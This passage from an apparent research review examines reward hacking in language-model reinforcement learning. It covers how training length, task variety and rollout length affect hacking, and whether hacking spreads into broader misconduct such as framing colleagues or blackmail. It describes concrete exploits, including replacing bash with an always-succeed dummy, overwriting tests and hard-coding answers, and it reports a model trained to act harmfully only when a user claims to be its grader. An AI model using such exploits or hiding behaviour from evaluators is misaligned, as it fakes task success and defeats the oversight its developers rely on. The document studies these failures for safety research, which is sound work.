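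These agents were not reward hacking, because their training reward was correct and they scored badly when the coin moved, whereas a model that hacks its reward scores well. The experiments still show that tasks too rare to affect the average score much can determine what an agent does elsewhere. If 2% of a developer's 1,000 environments had this corrective effect, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about two-thirds of the time. The shortened run could then produce a worse-behaved model than the full-length run, so cutting environments can exaggerate a problem as well as hide it.

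Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that keep returning to the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In the corner game, the agent learned the right goal with all of these methods when only 1% of levels were unusual. The methods worked less well as unusual levels became rarer. When the original set had none, a method could succeed only if it could create some by editing other levels. Choosing tasks carefully from a small sample is similarly limited by what the sample contains.

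### Memorized exploits or a general habit

Golechha and colleagues suggest that the variety of exploits affects what a model learns, though they did not test this. They observe that language models tend to learn the simplest solution to a task. When there are only a few exploits and they always work, as in their own runs, the simplest solution is to memorize them, but when there are a great many, it may be simpler to learn a general habit of working out what earns reward and pursuing it.

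More exploits may instead just teach the model more tricks. In an unfamiliar environment, a model with a general habit should look for weaknesses even where nothing resembles its training, while a model with a set of tricks should hack mainly where one of them applies.

One result suggests that a model trained on few exploits can do more than memorize them. On the number puzzles of Khalifa and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B nearly always cheated in the same way. The researchers then tested their models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and showed them up to three of the tests for each problem. The models used a different exploit there, writing code that returned the expected answers to the visible tests. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks rose from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning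 on examples and 17% after reinforcement learning.

Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit rewards rather than a single technique. That may be too strong. Training on number puzzles could also have made the models worse at ordinary programming. Fewer honest solutions would then pass the visible tests, so hacks would make up a larger share of the passing solutions even if the models hacked no more often. Hard-coding was not entirely new to the models either, since the original models did it occasionally.

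Another result suggests that skill at finding loopholes transfers. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models looked for loopholes in sets of regulations, and training continued after each loophole was closed. A model trained only on historical regulations found more of the loopholes in fictional and synthetic regulations than models trained directly on those. At its best checkpoint, it led by more than 15 percentage points on both. Choosing the best checkpoint overstates the result, and a model that can find loopholes won't necessarily use them during other work.

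In the most relevant experiment, Yudelson and Ivanov (*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*) trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a set of coding environments that included many kinds of exploit from the start, without telling the models about the exploits in advance. Both models learned to hack, with almost no sign of broader misconduct. However, the mix of environments changed during training, and Deng and colleagues found that task order can shift when hacking begins.

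Some of the hacking carried over to new environments. The trained models tried to cheat, and succeeded, more often than the originals in settings that included a chess game against a strong program and coding tasks with impossible tests. They also hacked more on the non-programming parts of the School of Reward Hacks test set. In another new environment, a model could try to speed up its calculations by acquiring more processors than it was allowed. Hacking there rose steadily over training, but the models mostly did it by running the long calculations before the timer started and reusing the results, which the researchers had not expected.

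In other environments the models missed exploits that the researchers considered obvious. In one, a maze, the model could have searched the file system for the program that calculated its reward. The few times the model found this program, it exploited it successfully, but it often didn't look very hard. More generally, the models tended to try the first exploit they thought of and then stop, even if that exploit failed.

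Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a wide set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them, but no general drive toward reward. The uneven results support this conclusion, but Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that nearly all their environments involved software engineering and that their training may have been too short or poorly tuned. A longer run might have made the models seek reward more consistently, so the result is weak evidence about a full-length run.

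Finished models also use some kinds of exploit more than others. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted weaknesses in text-based games and tested 12 models on four kinds of exploit. GPT-5.4-mini exploited bugs in the game's code in 40% of its attempts but never used the other three kinds. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of attempts but tampered with the opponent's input in only 5.7%. A test with one kind of exploit could have made either model look much safer than it was. These differences do not show what the models learned in training, since a model may also miss an exploit because it lacks the skill.

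Both ideas could be partly right, since a model can learn some tricks that work on many tasks and also become somewhat more inclined to look for new ones. A shortened run with only one exploitable environment can show that hacking spreads to new tasks, as Khalifa and colleagues' runs did, but not what practice with dozens of exploits would add.

### Varied tests with a shared weakness

A model may need fewer kinds of exploit than the number of environments suggests. Yudelson and Ivanov designed one group of tasks so that no single exploit would work on all of them. The tasks checked the model's work in different ways, and on many of them the model could not overwrite the tests or write code for special cases. But every test was a command that reported success in the usual way, by returning an exit code of zero.

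GPT-OSS 120B learned to replace bash, the program that ran the tests, with a dummy program that always returned zero, so every test appeared to pass. The model could then memorize one solution for tasks that should have required it to reason about each test. Kimi K2.5 also found a universal exploit.

Neither model came to rely on the universal exploit. GPT-OSS more often overwrote the tests or read the expected answers from a file, and Kimi most often wrote the expected answers into its code. Yudelson and Ivanov think the universal exploit might have become dominant with more reinforcement learning. If so, a model trained on these tasks would use many tricks after a short run but rely on a single one that works almost everywhere after a longer run. The effect of task variety would then depend on the number of training steps.

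A shared weakness also changes the coverage calculation, which treats each exploit as belonging to a single environment. If all 1,000 environments run their tests through the same replaceable program, any 20 of them will contain the weakness, so a researcher who keeps that program has no coverage problem for this exploit. Rebuilding the 20 tasks with a simpler and safer test program, however, removes the exploit from all of them.

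The clearest way to compare the two ideas would be to vary the number of exploitable environments, hold the number of steps fixed, and then test the models on unfamiliar exploits. No one seems to have published such an experiment on reward hacking. The closest experiments measure how well models perform ordinary tasks. Zeng and colleagues trained each of four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments with otherwise identical settings, then tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 other environments. Every model was more accurate after training on a larger collection. The single environment was multiplication, which can generate unlimited problems, so the improvement came from more kinds of task and not just more data.

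*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports a similar benefit for Llama 3.1 8B. The model did better on mathematics benchmarks after training on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments than after training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. The two training sets differed in the source of their problems as well as in the number of environments.

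If finding exploits is a skill like any other, these results suggest that varied training would help it generalize. However, an experiment on hacking would have to account for the number of attempts per environment. With 200 steps of 256 rollouts, a run on 20 environments makes 2,560 attempts at each, while a run on 1,000 makes about 51. A model in the broader run might fail to develop a general habit of hacking only because it had too few attempts at each exploit to learn any of them.

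### Shorter attempts

Researchers also save compute by making each attempt shorter. This can keep a model from finding an exploit even when the exploit's environment stays in the run, because looking through files and retrying after a failure take time.

An experiment by Roth and colleagues shows that the length of an attempt can matter a lot. In each of 20 attempts, a model played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, in a row and could remember the earlier games. It also had access to a simulated file system with the solution hidden in one file, and reading that file counted as a hack. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games to find and use the exploit, but once they had hacked, they almost always did so again. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 never hacked in this setting.

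Much of the repeated hacking has a simpler explanation than hacking being "addictive", as Roth and colleagues call it. Once a model has found the file, its memory of the earlier games includes the file's location and the fact that reading it works. Some attempts may also be more prone to hacking from the start, which would make a second hack more likely after a first even if the first did not influence the second.

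The models' weights did not change during the experiment, and each new series of ten games began with no memory of the last. The experiment therefore measures the discovery of an exploit within an attempt, not how an exploit becomes more common over hundreds of training updates. It cannot show how many training steps a model would need to start hacking in the first game.

The length of a rollout can still affect training by changing what the rollout contains. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of finding an exploit in each game and always uses it afterwards. A rollout of one game contains the exploit 10% of the time, while a rollout of ten games contains it 65% of the time. If the model starts searching only after it has lost a few games, one-game rollouts will never contain the exploit, however many are run.

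Rewarding brevity may have a similar effect. Yudelson and Ivanov slightly penalized length during training, and they suggest this may be one reason their models explored new environments so little. What looks like a failure to learn a general habit could therefore be partly a learned tendency to search less.

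## Whether learned cheating spreads to other misconduct

Cheating on coding tests does limited harm in itself. Researchers worry more that a model rewarded for cheating may also become more likely to lie, blackmail or sabotage in situations unrelated to code. They first observed this kind of spread, known as emergent misalignment, in models fine-tuned on insecure code. Yudelson and Ivanov recount that those models gave malicious advice and called for the enslavement of humans.

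Reinforcement learning might not have the same effect, because the model learns from its own attempts rather than from examples of bad behavior. But according to Golechha and colleagues, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned to reward hack in its production coding environments went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Experiments with open models have since given conflicting results, and one possible reason is that some runs were too short. If so, a shortened run can reveal reward hacking but miss its most serious consequence, the spread to other misconduct.

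### How researchers test for it

Several experiments use the same two role-played scenarios. In Frame Colleague, the model works as a trading assistant. It reads in emails that the firm will expand its AI trading program if one more human portfolio manager is found to have broken securities rules, and it has the opportunity to invent a violation. In Monitor Disruption, the company is about to introduce a system that can detect misalignment inside the model, and the model has information it could use for blackmail to stop the rollout. Other tests consist of direct questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.

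The results depend heavily on the judge. Golechha and colleagues found that the original judges marked small open models as misaligned for garbled text, for safety advice that mentioned firearms, or for replying that they had no goals. They switched to a single strict judge, Claude Opus 4.6, which flags only clear signs of bad intent, power-seeking, strategic deception or deliberate harm. They also dropped two of the six tests they had taken from Anthropic, because one had mostly caught evasive answers and the other required decoding a cipher that most open models could not read.

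Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, show how much the definition of misalignment can matter. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution, one version of which derived all its rules from American interests. Their judge rated 40.5% of answers from the model trained on that version as subtly misaligned, compared with 1% for the original model. But 74 of the 81 flagged answers were labeled "politically sensitive", and Khursheed and colleagues thought the judge was too strict with a model that took America's side. They found no egregious misalignment, which they defined more narrowly.

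### Frequent hacking, patchy misconduct

Golechha and colleagues taught models to hack in three settings, describing the exploits in the prompt, only in synthetic documents, or, because of a configuration mistake, in both. The table gives the rate of misaligned behavior on each test for seven of their runs.

| Model | Where it read about the exploits | Insecure-code study's questions | Alignment questions | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague | Published average |
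|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% | 6.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Olmo 7B | Documents | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 32B | Documents | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 7B | Both | 4.4% | 10.5% | 3.0% | 71.0% | 14.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Both | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

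Most of the published averages are between about 4% and 15%. Each equals the sum of the four scores divided by six, so the calculation seems to count the two dropped tests as zeros. Dividing by four would make every average 1.5 times as high, without changing the order of the models.

In the Olmo models, Frame Colleague accounts for 65 of the 77 points behind the 12.8% average. Framing an innocent person two times out of three is a serious fault, but it is weak evidence of a generally malicious character when the same model gives misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the questions from the insecure-code study. GPT-OSS 20B showed its misconduct mainly in the other scenario.

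These rates also include some misconduct that would have appeared without any hacking. In the documents setting, Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than a copy that Golechha and colleagues trained with the loopholes closed. The result for Olmo 7B was less clear because its copy also became more misaligned. GPT-OSS 120B hardly changed when the prompt alone described the exploits, and its average misalignment fell significantly when it had the documents as well.

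Chance differences between runs were large. In a second Olmo 7B run with the same documents, the model framed the colleague 39% of the time, compared with 65% in the first. A researcher comparing one short run with one long run could easily mistake a gap of that size for an effect of training longer.

Low scores on these tests may partly reflect the models' limits. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, the method that first produced emergent misalignment, its average score rose by only about four percentage points, so the effect of reinforcement learning was not especially weak by comparison. The models may also have behaved better because they recognized that they were being tested. Telling one hacking model in the prompt that it was being evaluated reduced its misconduct more than instructing it to act ethically did, but Golechha and colleagues are not confident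 in the effect because they tested only two models and used small samples.

Yudelson and Ivanov ran the six tests on GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 before and after training on a varied set of hackable tasks, and the misconduct scores stayed close to zero. Kimi sometimes failed Monitor Disruption, but it had done so before training. They also found no significant difference in GPT-OSS when they used Petri, a tool in which one language model holds long conversations with another to draw out bad behavior.

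They then tried to provoke emergent misalignment. Partway through training, they added a prompt that condemned reward hacking in extreme terms, so that any further hacking would be disobedient. The reward fell briefly and then recovered. After about 50 steps, the model hacked slightly more on one set of impossible tasks but otherwise behaved as before, and its reasoning never mentioned the warning. However, the model already hacked habitually before the warning was added, so it may only have learned to ignore it. The result might have been different if the warning had been there from the first step.

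A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post wrote that several unpublished attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reward hacking had also failed. If that is true, the published experiments make the effect look easier to produce than it is.

Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b for 50 steps on part of the same collection of tasks, with 40 tasks per step and eight attempts at each. On coding problems whose tests contradict the instructions, the model's hack rate rose from 3% to 38%. Egregious emergent misalignment stayed at or below 0.5% in every model they trained, with or without the constitution. Each test used 200 answers, so 0.5% is one answer. A model with a true rate of 1% would produce at most one misaligned answer about 40% of the time, so the test could miss a small effect.

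Their experiment also included a control that many others lack. They trained two constitution-following models for 50 steps on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, restoring the tests before grading so that the models could not pass by tampering with them. One model followed rules its constitution simply assigned, and the other followed the rules derived from American interests. In both models, hacking fell below its starting rate on a benchmark of impossible tasks built from real software repositories. This suggests that ordinary coding practice does not necessarily make a model cheat more, though results on the other benchmarks were mixed. On a second set of impossible tasks, the first model's hack rate was 0.5% and the second's rose to 6.4%, compared with 52% and 13%, respectively, after training on hackable tasks. On School of Reward Hacks, a set of mostly written tasks with exploitable grading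 rules, the first model's rate rose from 23% to 30%.

Most of the rise in lying after training on hackable tasks cannot be attributed to learning to hack, because lying also rose in the control runs, which used ordinary coding practice. On a test of honesty, the first model lied in 18.6% of cases before the training, 29.4% after training on hackable tasks, and 25.2% after ordinary practice. In the second model, ordinary practice raised lying more than the hackable tasks did, to 22.7% against 20.0%. Each model had only one ordinary run, so the exact figures mean little.

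### Broad misconduct after 24 steps

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a positive result after training Llama 3.3 70B for only 24 steps, with a batch size of 4, on 103 coding problems. They made the tests incorrect and described exploits in the prompt, such as ending the program before any test ran. By the last checkpoint, the runs that learned to hack did so nearly 100% of the time.

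Jose and Stastny measured misconduct by averaging ten scores, eight from Petri and one each from Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague. The average rose clearly as models learned to hack, and runs that never learned to hack showed no such rise. The result comes from five runs in this setting, so it is much less likely to be an accident of one run.

The scores are not comparable with Golechha and colleagues' percentages. Petri's contribution to the scores covers both serious misconduct, such as deceiving the user without prompting, and milder faults, such as doing something disappointing or giving reasoning that does not match the answer. The two studies' results could therefore differ partly because they measured different things.

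Jose and Stastny also tried inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents a bad behavior as acceptable to keep the model from generalizing it to other misconduct. They added a sentence saying that reward hacking counted as aligned behavior in this case. The models still learned to hack, but their misconduct scores stayed close to those of models that had not learned to hack. The tasks and the number of steps were the same, so the difference must come from the prompt. Golechha and colleagues had found no such benefit. Of the six prompt endings they tried on Olmo 7B, the ones that permitted or requested hacking led to the most misconduct in the two scenarios.

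Putting the same permission into synthetic documents backfired. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that portrayed reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards, its answers favored reward hacking, even under pressure in a debate. But after it learned to hack, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misconduct across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models without the documents. The documents had already raised the Monitor Disruption score before any reinforcement learning, but the two groups still differed when the researchers left that test out.

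Another experiment used about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Models that were trained on these documents and then learned to hack gave consequentialist answers to ethical questions considerably more often. Neither the documents nor the hacking had much effect alone. Training on documents about reward hackers can therefore influence what else a model learns when it learns to hack.

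During the coding run in which they tracked the model's awareness of exploits, Beigi and colleagues also asked it the questions from the insecure-code study at every checkpoint. These questions are unrelated to programming tests. In a linear fit, the combined awareness measure accounts for 77% of the variation in the rate of misaligned answers between checkpoints (R² = 0.77).

Awareness and misconduct both rise during training, and any two rising quantities will correlate. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that awareness rose about 45 steps before misconduct. An early rise is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't show that awareness causes misconduct, since one of two unrelated trends will usually come first. Awareness passed its threshold near step 124 and misconduct began to rise near step 170, but sustained hacking began at step 164 (at a 25% hack rate). The data fit the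 idea that hacking causes misconduct about as well as they fit the idea that awareness does.

One of the copies that Beigi and colleagues made at step 180 could help separate these possibilities. After training on the complete tests, it rarely hacked but could still explain the exploits. If its misconduct fell along with its hacking, awareness of the exploits alone would be a poor explanation. If its misconduct kept rising, the cause might be an effect of longer training unrelated to the flawed reward.

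### Whether the failures came from short training

| Experiment | Starting models | Steps | Training tasks | How models learned of the exploits | Misconduct beyond hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B and 32B, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | At least 1,200 in one Olmo run | Contest programming, three exploits | Prompt, documents or both | Inconsistent, mostly in two scenarios |
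| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.5 | Total not given | Varied, mostly software engineering, many exploits | By trial and error | Almost none |
| Khursheed and colleagues | GPT-OSS 20B, with and without a constitution | 50 | Part of Yudelson and Ivanov's collection | By trial and error | Egregious misalignment at most 0.5% |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | 24 | 103 coding problems with incorrect tests | Prompt, in some runs also documents | Broad |
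| Beigi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | About 200 | Contest programming, three exploits | By trial and error | Rises over the run |

Yudelson and Ivanov themselves write that they may not have trained "hard or long enough". Near the end of the GPT-OSS run, the model began putting random tokens into a small share of its attempts. They discarded that part of the run, so the model they tested had trained for less time than they intended. But they also say that they did quite a lot of training and that GPT-OSS had learned to hack robustly.

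In the table, the number of steps does not predict the outcome, and the clearest misconduct appeared after 24 steps. The 1,200-step figure comes from *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), which tested checkpoints released by Golechha and colleagues. Golechha and colleagues' Olmo results were patchy. The o3 checkpoints described earlier, which came from a production run, gave no misaligned answers to two of these question sets, but OpenAI had also seen very little successful hacking in that run.

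This comparison shows only that emergent misalignment doesn't always need a long run. The experiments differ in almost every other respect, including how much each step changes the model. A run of 24 steps at a high learning rate can change a model more than a longer run with small updates. Whatever Llama's result after 24 steps, a model that shows no misconduct after 50 steps might still show some after 5,000.

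In Jose and Stastny's runs and in Beigi and colleagues' run, misconduct rose at about the same point as hacking, so a run that stops before hacking is common will probably miss the misconduct too. Jose and Stastny suggest that further training might not make the misconduct worse, because once every attempt in a group hacks successfully, every advantage is zero and the model stops changing. In their runs with documents, hacking took over within 10 to 15 steps, and misconduct then stayed flat until the end.

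When attempts are sampled in groups of 16, learning slows quickly as the hacking rate nears 100%. If the model hacks 99% of the time, the chance that a group contains at least one attempt without a hack is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. At 99.9%, it is 1.6%. Extending such a run from 24 steps to 2,400 would therefore add few substantial updates.

That argument depends on a small set of tasks that can all be exploited with the same tricks. A developer's training mix contains many environments, and the model may exploit one in its first hundred steps and another only after several thousand. Each new exploit leads to more updates that reward cheating. Even in Beigi and colleagues' run, with only three exploits, the hack rate leveled off near 65%, so many groups would still have contained both hacks and other attempts. Jose and Stastny's flat line is good evidence about what happens after hacking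 saturates, but little evidence about runs in which it never does.

Few researchers have tested run length directly. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* doubled its runs from 400 steps to 800 and compared hack rates and coding performance, but not wider misconduct.

### Other differences between the experiments

The starting model is a better-supported explanation than the number of steps. Golechha and colleagues gave four models nearly the same training, and the Olmo models generally became more misaligned than the GPT-OSS ones. The GPT-OSS models were probably not less misaligned because they were reluctant to hack. When EleutherAI fine-tuned models on exploits, GPT-OSS 20B kept hacking without encouragement far more readily than Qwen 3 32B. Yudelson and Ivanov also produced emergent misalignment in both GPT-OSS and Kimi by fine-tuning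 them on examples of bad behavior, so neither is immune to it.

A commenter on their post suggested that models without earlier training in step-by-step reasoning are more susceptible. This fits the table quite well, since Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5-Coder and the Olmo versions in question are not reasoning models, while GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5 are. But the two groups also come from different developers and had different post-training, so the pattern could have several causes. Another commenter suggested that some models have a more consistent character across situations, which would let a change in one situation spread to others. Golechha and colleagues similarly guess that cheating may not spread in many open models because these models have only a weak sense of who they are, and may not conclude from having done bad things that they are bad models.

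Earlier safety training could either reduce or increase the spread of cheating to other misconduct. A model that has learned to regard cheating as wrong may resist cheating, or it may cheat anyway and take that as a sign that it is a bad model. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that safety training can increase or decrease the harmful behavior that reinforcement learning produces, depending on the design of the environment. In Khursheed and colleagues' coding experiment, the models with a constitution and the model without one all showed almost no egregious misalignment, so the experiment doesn't show whether a constitution helps prevent it.

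Their other experiment does show that the protection from earlier training can wear off. They rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests of this kind, while the models with a constitution did so for 60%. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same. If the run had stopped at 60 steps, the constitution would have seemed to give lasting protection, although it only slowed the change. This training rewarded the harmful behavior directly, so it doesn't show how long such protection would last against misconduct that spreads from hacking.

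Synthetic documents clearly affect the outcome, but they are not necessary. Golechha and colleagues found misconduct in runs that used only a prompt, as did Jose and Stastny. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that prompts and documents may both work by giving the model a ready-made concept of reward hacking that it already associates with bad character. Their own models learned each trick without anything labelling it as reward hacking. Beigi and colleagues' model had neither hints nor documents and still gave more misaligned answers as training went on, which counts against this explanation if hacking caused the increase.

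The penalty for drifting from the starting model explains little. Golechha and colleagues saw more misconduct without the penalty in some comparisons, perhaps because models trained with it hacked without mentioning the hacking in their written reasoning. But the difference was not consistent, since Olmo 7B averaged 4.0% misconduct without the penalty and 4.3% with it. Yudelson and Ivanov used no penalty, so a penalty cannot explain why they found almost no misconduct.

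Researchers disagree about whether task variety increases misconduct. Golechha and colleagues expect it to, because varied exploits may teach a model a general habit of pursuing reward. Yudelson and Ivanov consider the opposite possibility, that a model with a few tricks that always work comes to see itself as a cheat, while a model with many learns them as separate skills. The results in the table fit this second explanation better, since the most varied tasks led to the least misconduct. But those experiments also used different models, GPT-OSS and Kimi, and nobody has tried the same variety of tasks on Llama or Olmo.

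A strict judge is also an unlikely explanation for Yudelson and Ivanov's result. Their scores were around 1% with a different judge, while Golechha and colleagues still found plenty of misconduct with their strict one. A more serious possibility is that the tests missed the contexts in which the models misbehave. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common countermeasures can hide emergent misalignment, so that a model behaves well on standard questions but badly in contexts that resemble its training. A commenter asked Yudelson and Ivanov whether they had tested their models with the prompts used in training.

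Khursheed and colleagues deliberately created an extreme case by rewarding gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests only when the user first claimed to be one of its graders, and penalizing it for answering them otherwise. Halfway through the run, the model answered up to a third of harmful requests without the claim. By the end, after 150 steps, it gave harmful answers to 96% of requests with the claim and under 1% of those without it. An ordinary safety test would therefore have detected the problem midway through the run but missed it at the end.

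### An experiment to isolate run length

The most informative model to start with would be one like GPT-OSS 120B, in which learning to hack through reinforcement learning has so far caused almost no emergent misalignment. Researchers would train it on hackable tasks for several thousand steps and save checkpoints at, say, 50, 200, 1,000 and 5,000 steps. They would keep the tasks, learning rate, group size and penalty the same throughout, and give the model no hints or documents. They would then run the same tests on every checkpoint, including some that resemble the training tasks, and score the results with the same judge.

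If hacking saturates, the later steps will change almost nothing. The better way to prevent this is to use one fixed pool of tasks in which hacking often fails, so that most groups contain both failures and successes. Adding new exploits as the model masters the old ones would also keep the updates coming, but later checkpoints would then differ from earlier ones in task variety too. With a fixed pool, if the hack rate settles at 60% by step 200 and misconduct keeps rising until step 5,000, a higher hack rate cannot explain the later rise.

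A second group of runs would use the same tasks with the loopholes closed. This comparison is needed because ordinary training can also make a model lie more, as Khursheed and colleagues' honesty scores show. A gap between the two groups that is near zero early on and widens with further steps would support the short-training explanation. If the gap instead appears when hacking does and then stays constant, a short run that continues past the point where hacking starts would be enough.

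The experiment needs several runs of each kind. Jose and Stastny compared groups by calculating how often a random division of the runs would produce a difference as large as the one they saw. With three runs in each group, there are 20 possible divisions, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.1, even if the groups separate perfectly. With five in each group, there are 252, and the minimum is 0.008. Ten runs of several thousand steps on a 120-billion-parameter model would be expensive. It would be cheaper to start by training the models that Yudelson and Ivanov have released for longer, with settings that avoid the random tokens, to see whether the misconduct they failed to find appears later.

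## Predicting a long run from short ones

A few short runs could replace ten runs of several thousand steps if they predicted how the longer runs would turn out. Researchers have had some success forecasting task performance this way, and more recently forecasting when reward hacking will become dominant.

### Extrapolating task performance

In their mathematics runs, Khatri and colleagues found that performance followed an S-shaped curve:

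R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, in GPU hours, and R(C) is the average pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from the training set. The other four quantities describe a particular training recipe:

- R0 is the pass rate before reinforcement learning.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model would approach with unlimited compute.
- Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, A − R0.
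- B sets how steep the curve is. At a tenth of Cmid, the model has made 9% of its total gain if B is 1, but only 1% if B is 2. At ten times Cmid, it has made 91% or 99%.

For their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-shaped curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU hours and predicted the rest of the run, up to 100,000. The pass rate stayed close to the prediction. They also fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU hours of a run with a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, and predicted its progress up to 45,000. For the largest run, a power law, the usual formula for forecasting pre-training, predicted a ceiling of 100%, while the S-shaped curve predicted 64.5%. The pass rate leveled off near 65%.

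These forecasts started from runs that were already long. In the largest run, 50,000 GPU hours was about 3,700 steps. Khatri and colleagues also left the first 1,500 GPU hours, or about 1,000 steps in most of their runs, out of their fits because early results often departed from the later trend. Most of the reward hacking experiments described so far would have ended within that excluded period.

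The prediction also depends on the recipe staying stable. Some of the recipes in the study broke down after a few thousand GPU hours, and the formula can't predict a breakdown. Short comparisons can also favor the wrong setting. Raising the answer limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to a higher performance ceiling.

A short run may fit very different ceilings equally well. The table compares two curves with R0 = 0.2 and B = 1.

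| Compute C | A = 0.6, Cmid = 1,000 | A = 0.8, Cmid = 1,550 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.219 | 0.219 |
| 100 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 200 | 0.267 | 0.269 |
| 1,000 | 0.400 | 0.435 |
| 10,000 | 0.564 | 0.719 |

Up to C = 200, the two curves differ by at most 0.002. Even with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, as in Khatri and colleagues' evaluations, a measured pass rate near 0.27 can have a standard error of up to 0.0035 from sampling alone. Far below Cmid, a curve with B = 1 is almost a straight line with slope (A − R0)/Cmid. The slope is 0.00040 for one curve and 0.00039 for the other, so the early data determine this ratio fairly well but not the ceiling.

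In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted curves to benchmark scores through step 200, then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The forecasts were highly reliable for mathematics benchmarks and for the average across benchmarks, but less so for coding and planning. Unlike Khatri and colleagues, they used benchmarks from outside the training set, which are a harder test of a forecast.

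They also tried a simpler formula, in which the score rises by a constant amount each time compute doubles. Through step 200, it was often nearly indistinguishable from the S-shaped curve, so those steps were not enough to tell which formula would hold. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler formula, while the model trained on both subjects leveled off, as the S-shaped curve predicted.

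The fitted ceilings were least certain for the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. The mathematics-only model scored 35.3% at step 200, but the fit put its ceiling at 100% and its midpoint at 20,000 steps, a hundred times as many steps as the data covered. For the other model, the same scores gave a ceiling of 48.5% with compute measured in GPU hours and 38.0% with compute measured in steps. That model had already reached 36.7%, so the predicted remaining improvement was 11.8 points in the first fit and 1.3 points in the second.

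*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a much longer extrapolation, with forecasts up to a hundred times beyond the data. These forecasts were possible because an agent's Elo rating, a measure of relative skill best known from chess, rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. The average reward per episode, a standard measure for game-playing and control agents, was not smooth enough for this. A better measure can therefore extend a forecast's range, but the study offers little evidence about language models that can cheat on their tests.

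### What a reward curve leaves out

If the same flawed program scores both the training and held-out problems, the curve counts hacks as successes. A pass rate of 60% could be 55% genuine solutions and 5% hacks, or 10% genuine solutions and 50% hacks. In the coding run that Beigi and colleagues followed, someone might have extrapolated the training pass rate accurately without learning that the true pass rate fell.

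Fitting the same curve to the true score would not have helped, because the formula's predicted score always rises with compute when A is above R0. A curve fitted to the true pass rate over the first 100 steps of that run would have predicted a plateau no lower than about 0.49, the peak. The formula of Gao and colleagues allows for a fall, but their examples showed that two curves that peak at very different points can look much alike early on.

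An exploit may also be too rare to affect the curve during the steps used for the fit. In the earlier simplified growth model, with c = 0.05, an exploit that starts in one rollout in 10,000 reaches 0.5% of rollouts at step 80 and 96% at step 250. A curve fitted to the first 80 steps would describe honest learning almost perfectly, but forecasting the rest of the run would require a separate model of how hacking spreads.

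### Simulating hacking before a run

Deng and colleagues built such a model, a simulator called SimHack. It predicts the onset of hacking in a recipe that nobody has run, with onset defined as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. SimHack contains no language model. For each puzzle, it tracks only the probabilities that an attempt is correct, that it is a hack, and that it is anything else, such as an ordinary failure. A simulation has five steps:

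1. Researchers measure the starting probabilities by sampling the target model before training. In the run_tests() environment, they used 1,024 attempts at each puzzle.
2. The simulator picks the puzzles for the next training step in the order set by the recipe.
3. It draws an outcome at random for each attempt. If a puzzle's probability of hacking is 1%, there is a 15% chance that at least one of 16 attempts is a hack.
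4. It gives every attempt an advantage, much as GRPO would, and uses these to adjust the probabilities for all the puzzles, including those not in the batch.
5. It repeats this until the end of the run, then starts again with new random draws. A hundred simulations of the same recipe give a range of onsets instead of a single prediction.

The adjustment in the fourth step is what SimHack learns from real training runs. For each puzzle, the simulator stores one offset for hacking and another for correct solutions, both starting at zero. For hacking,

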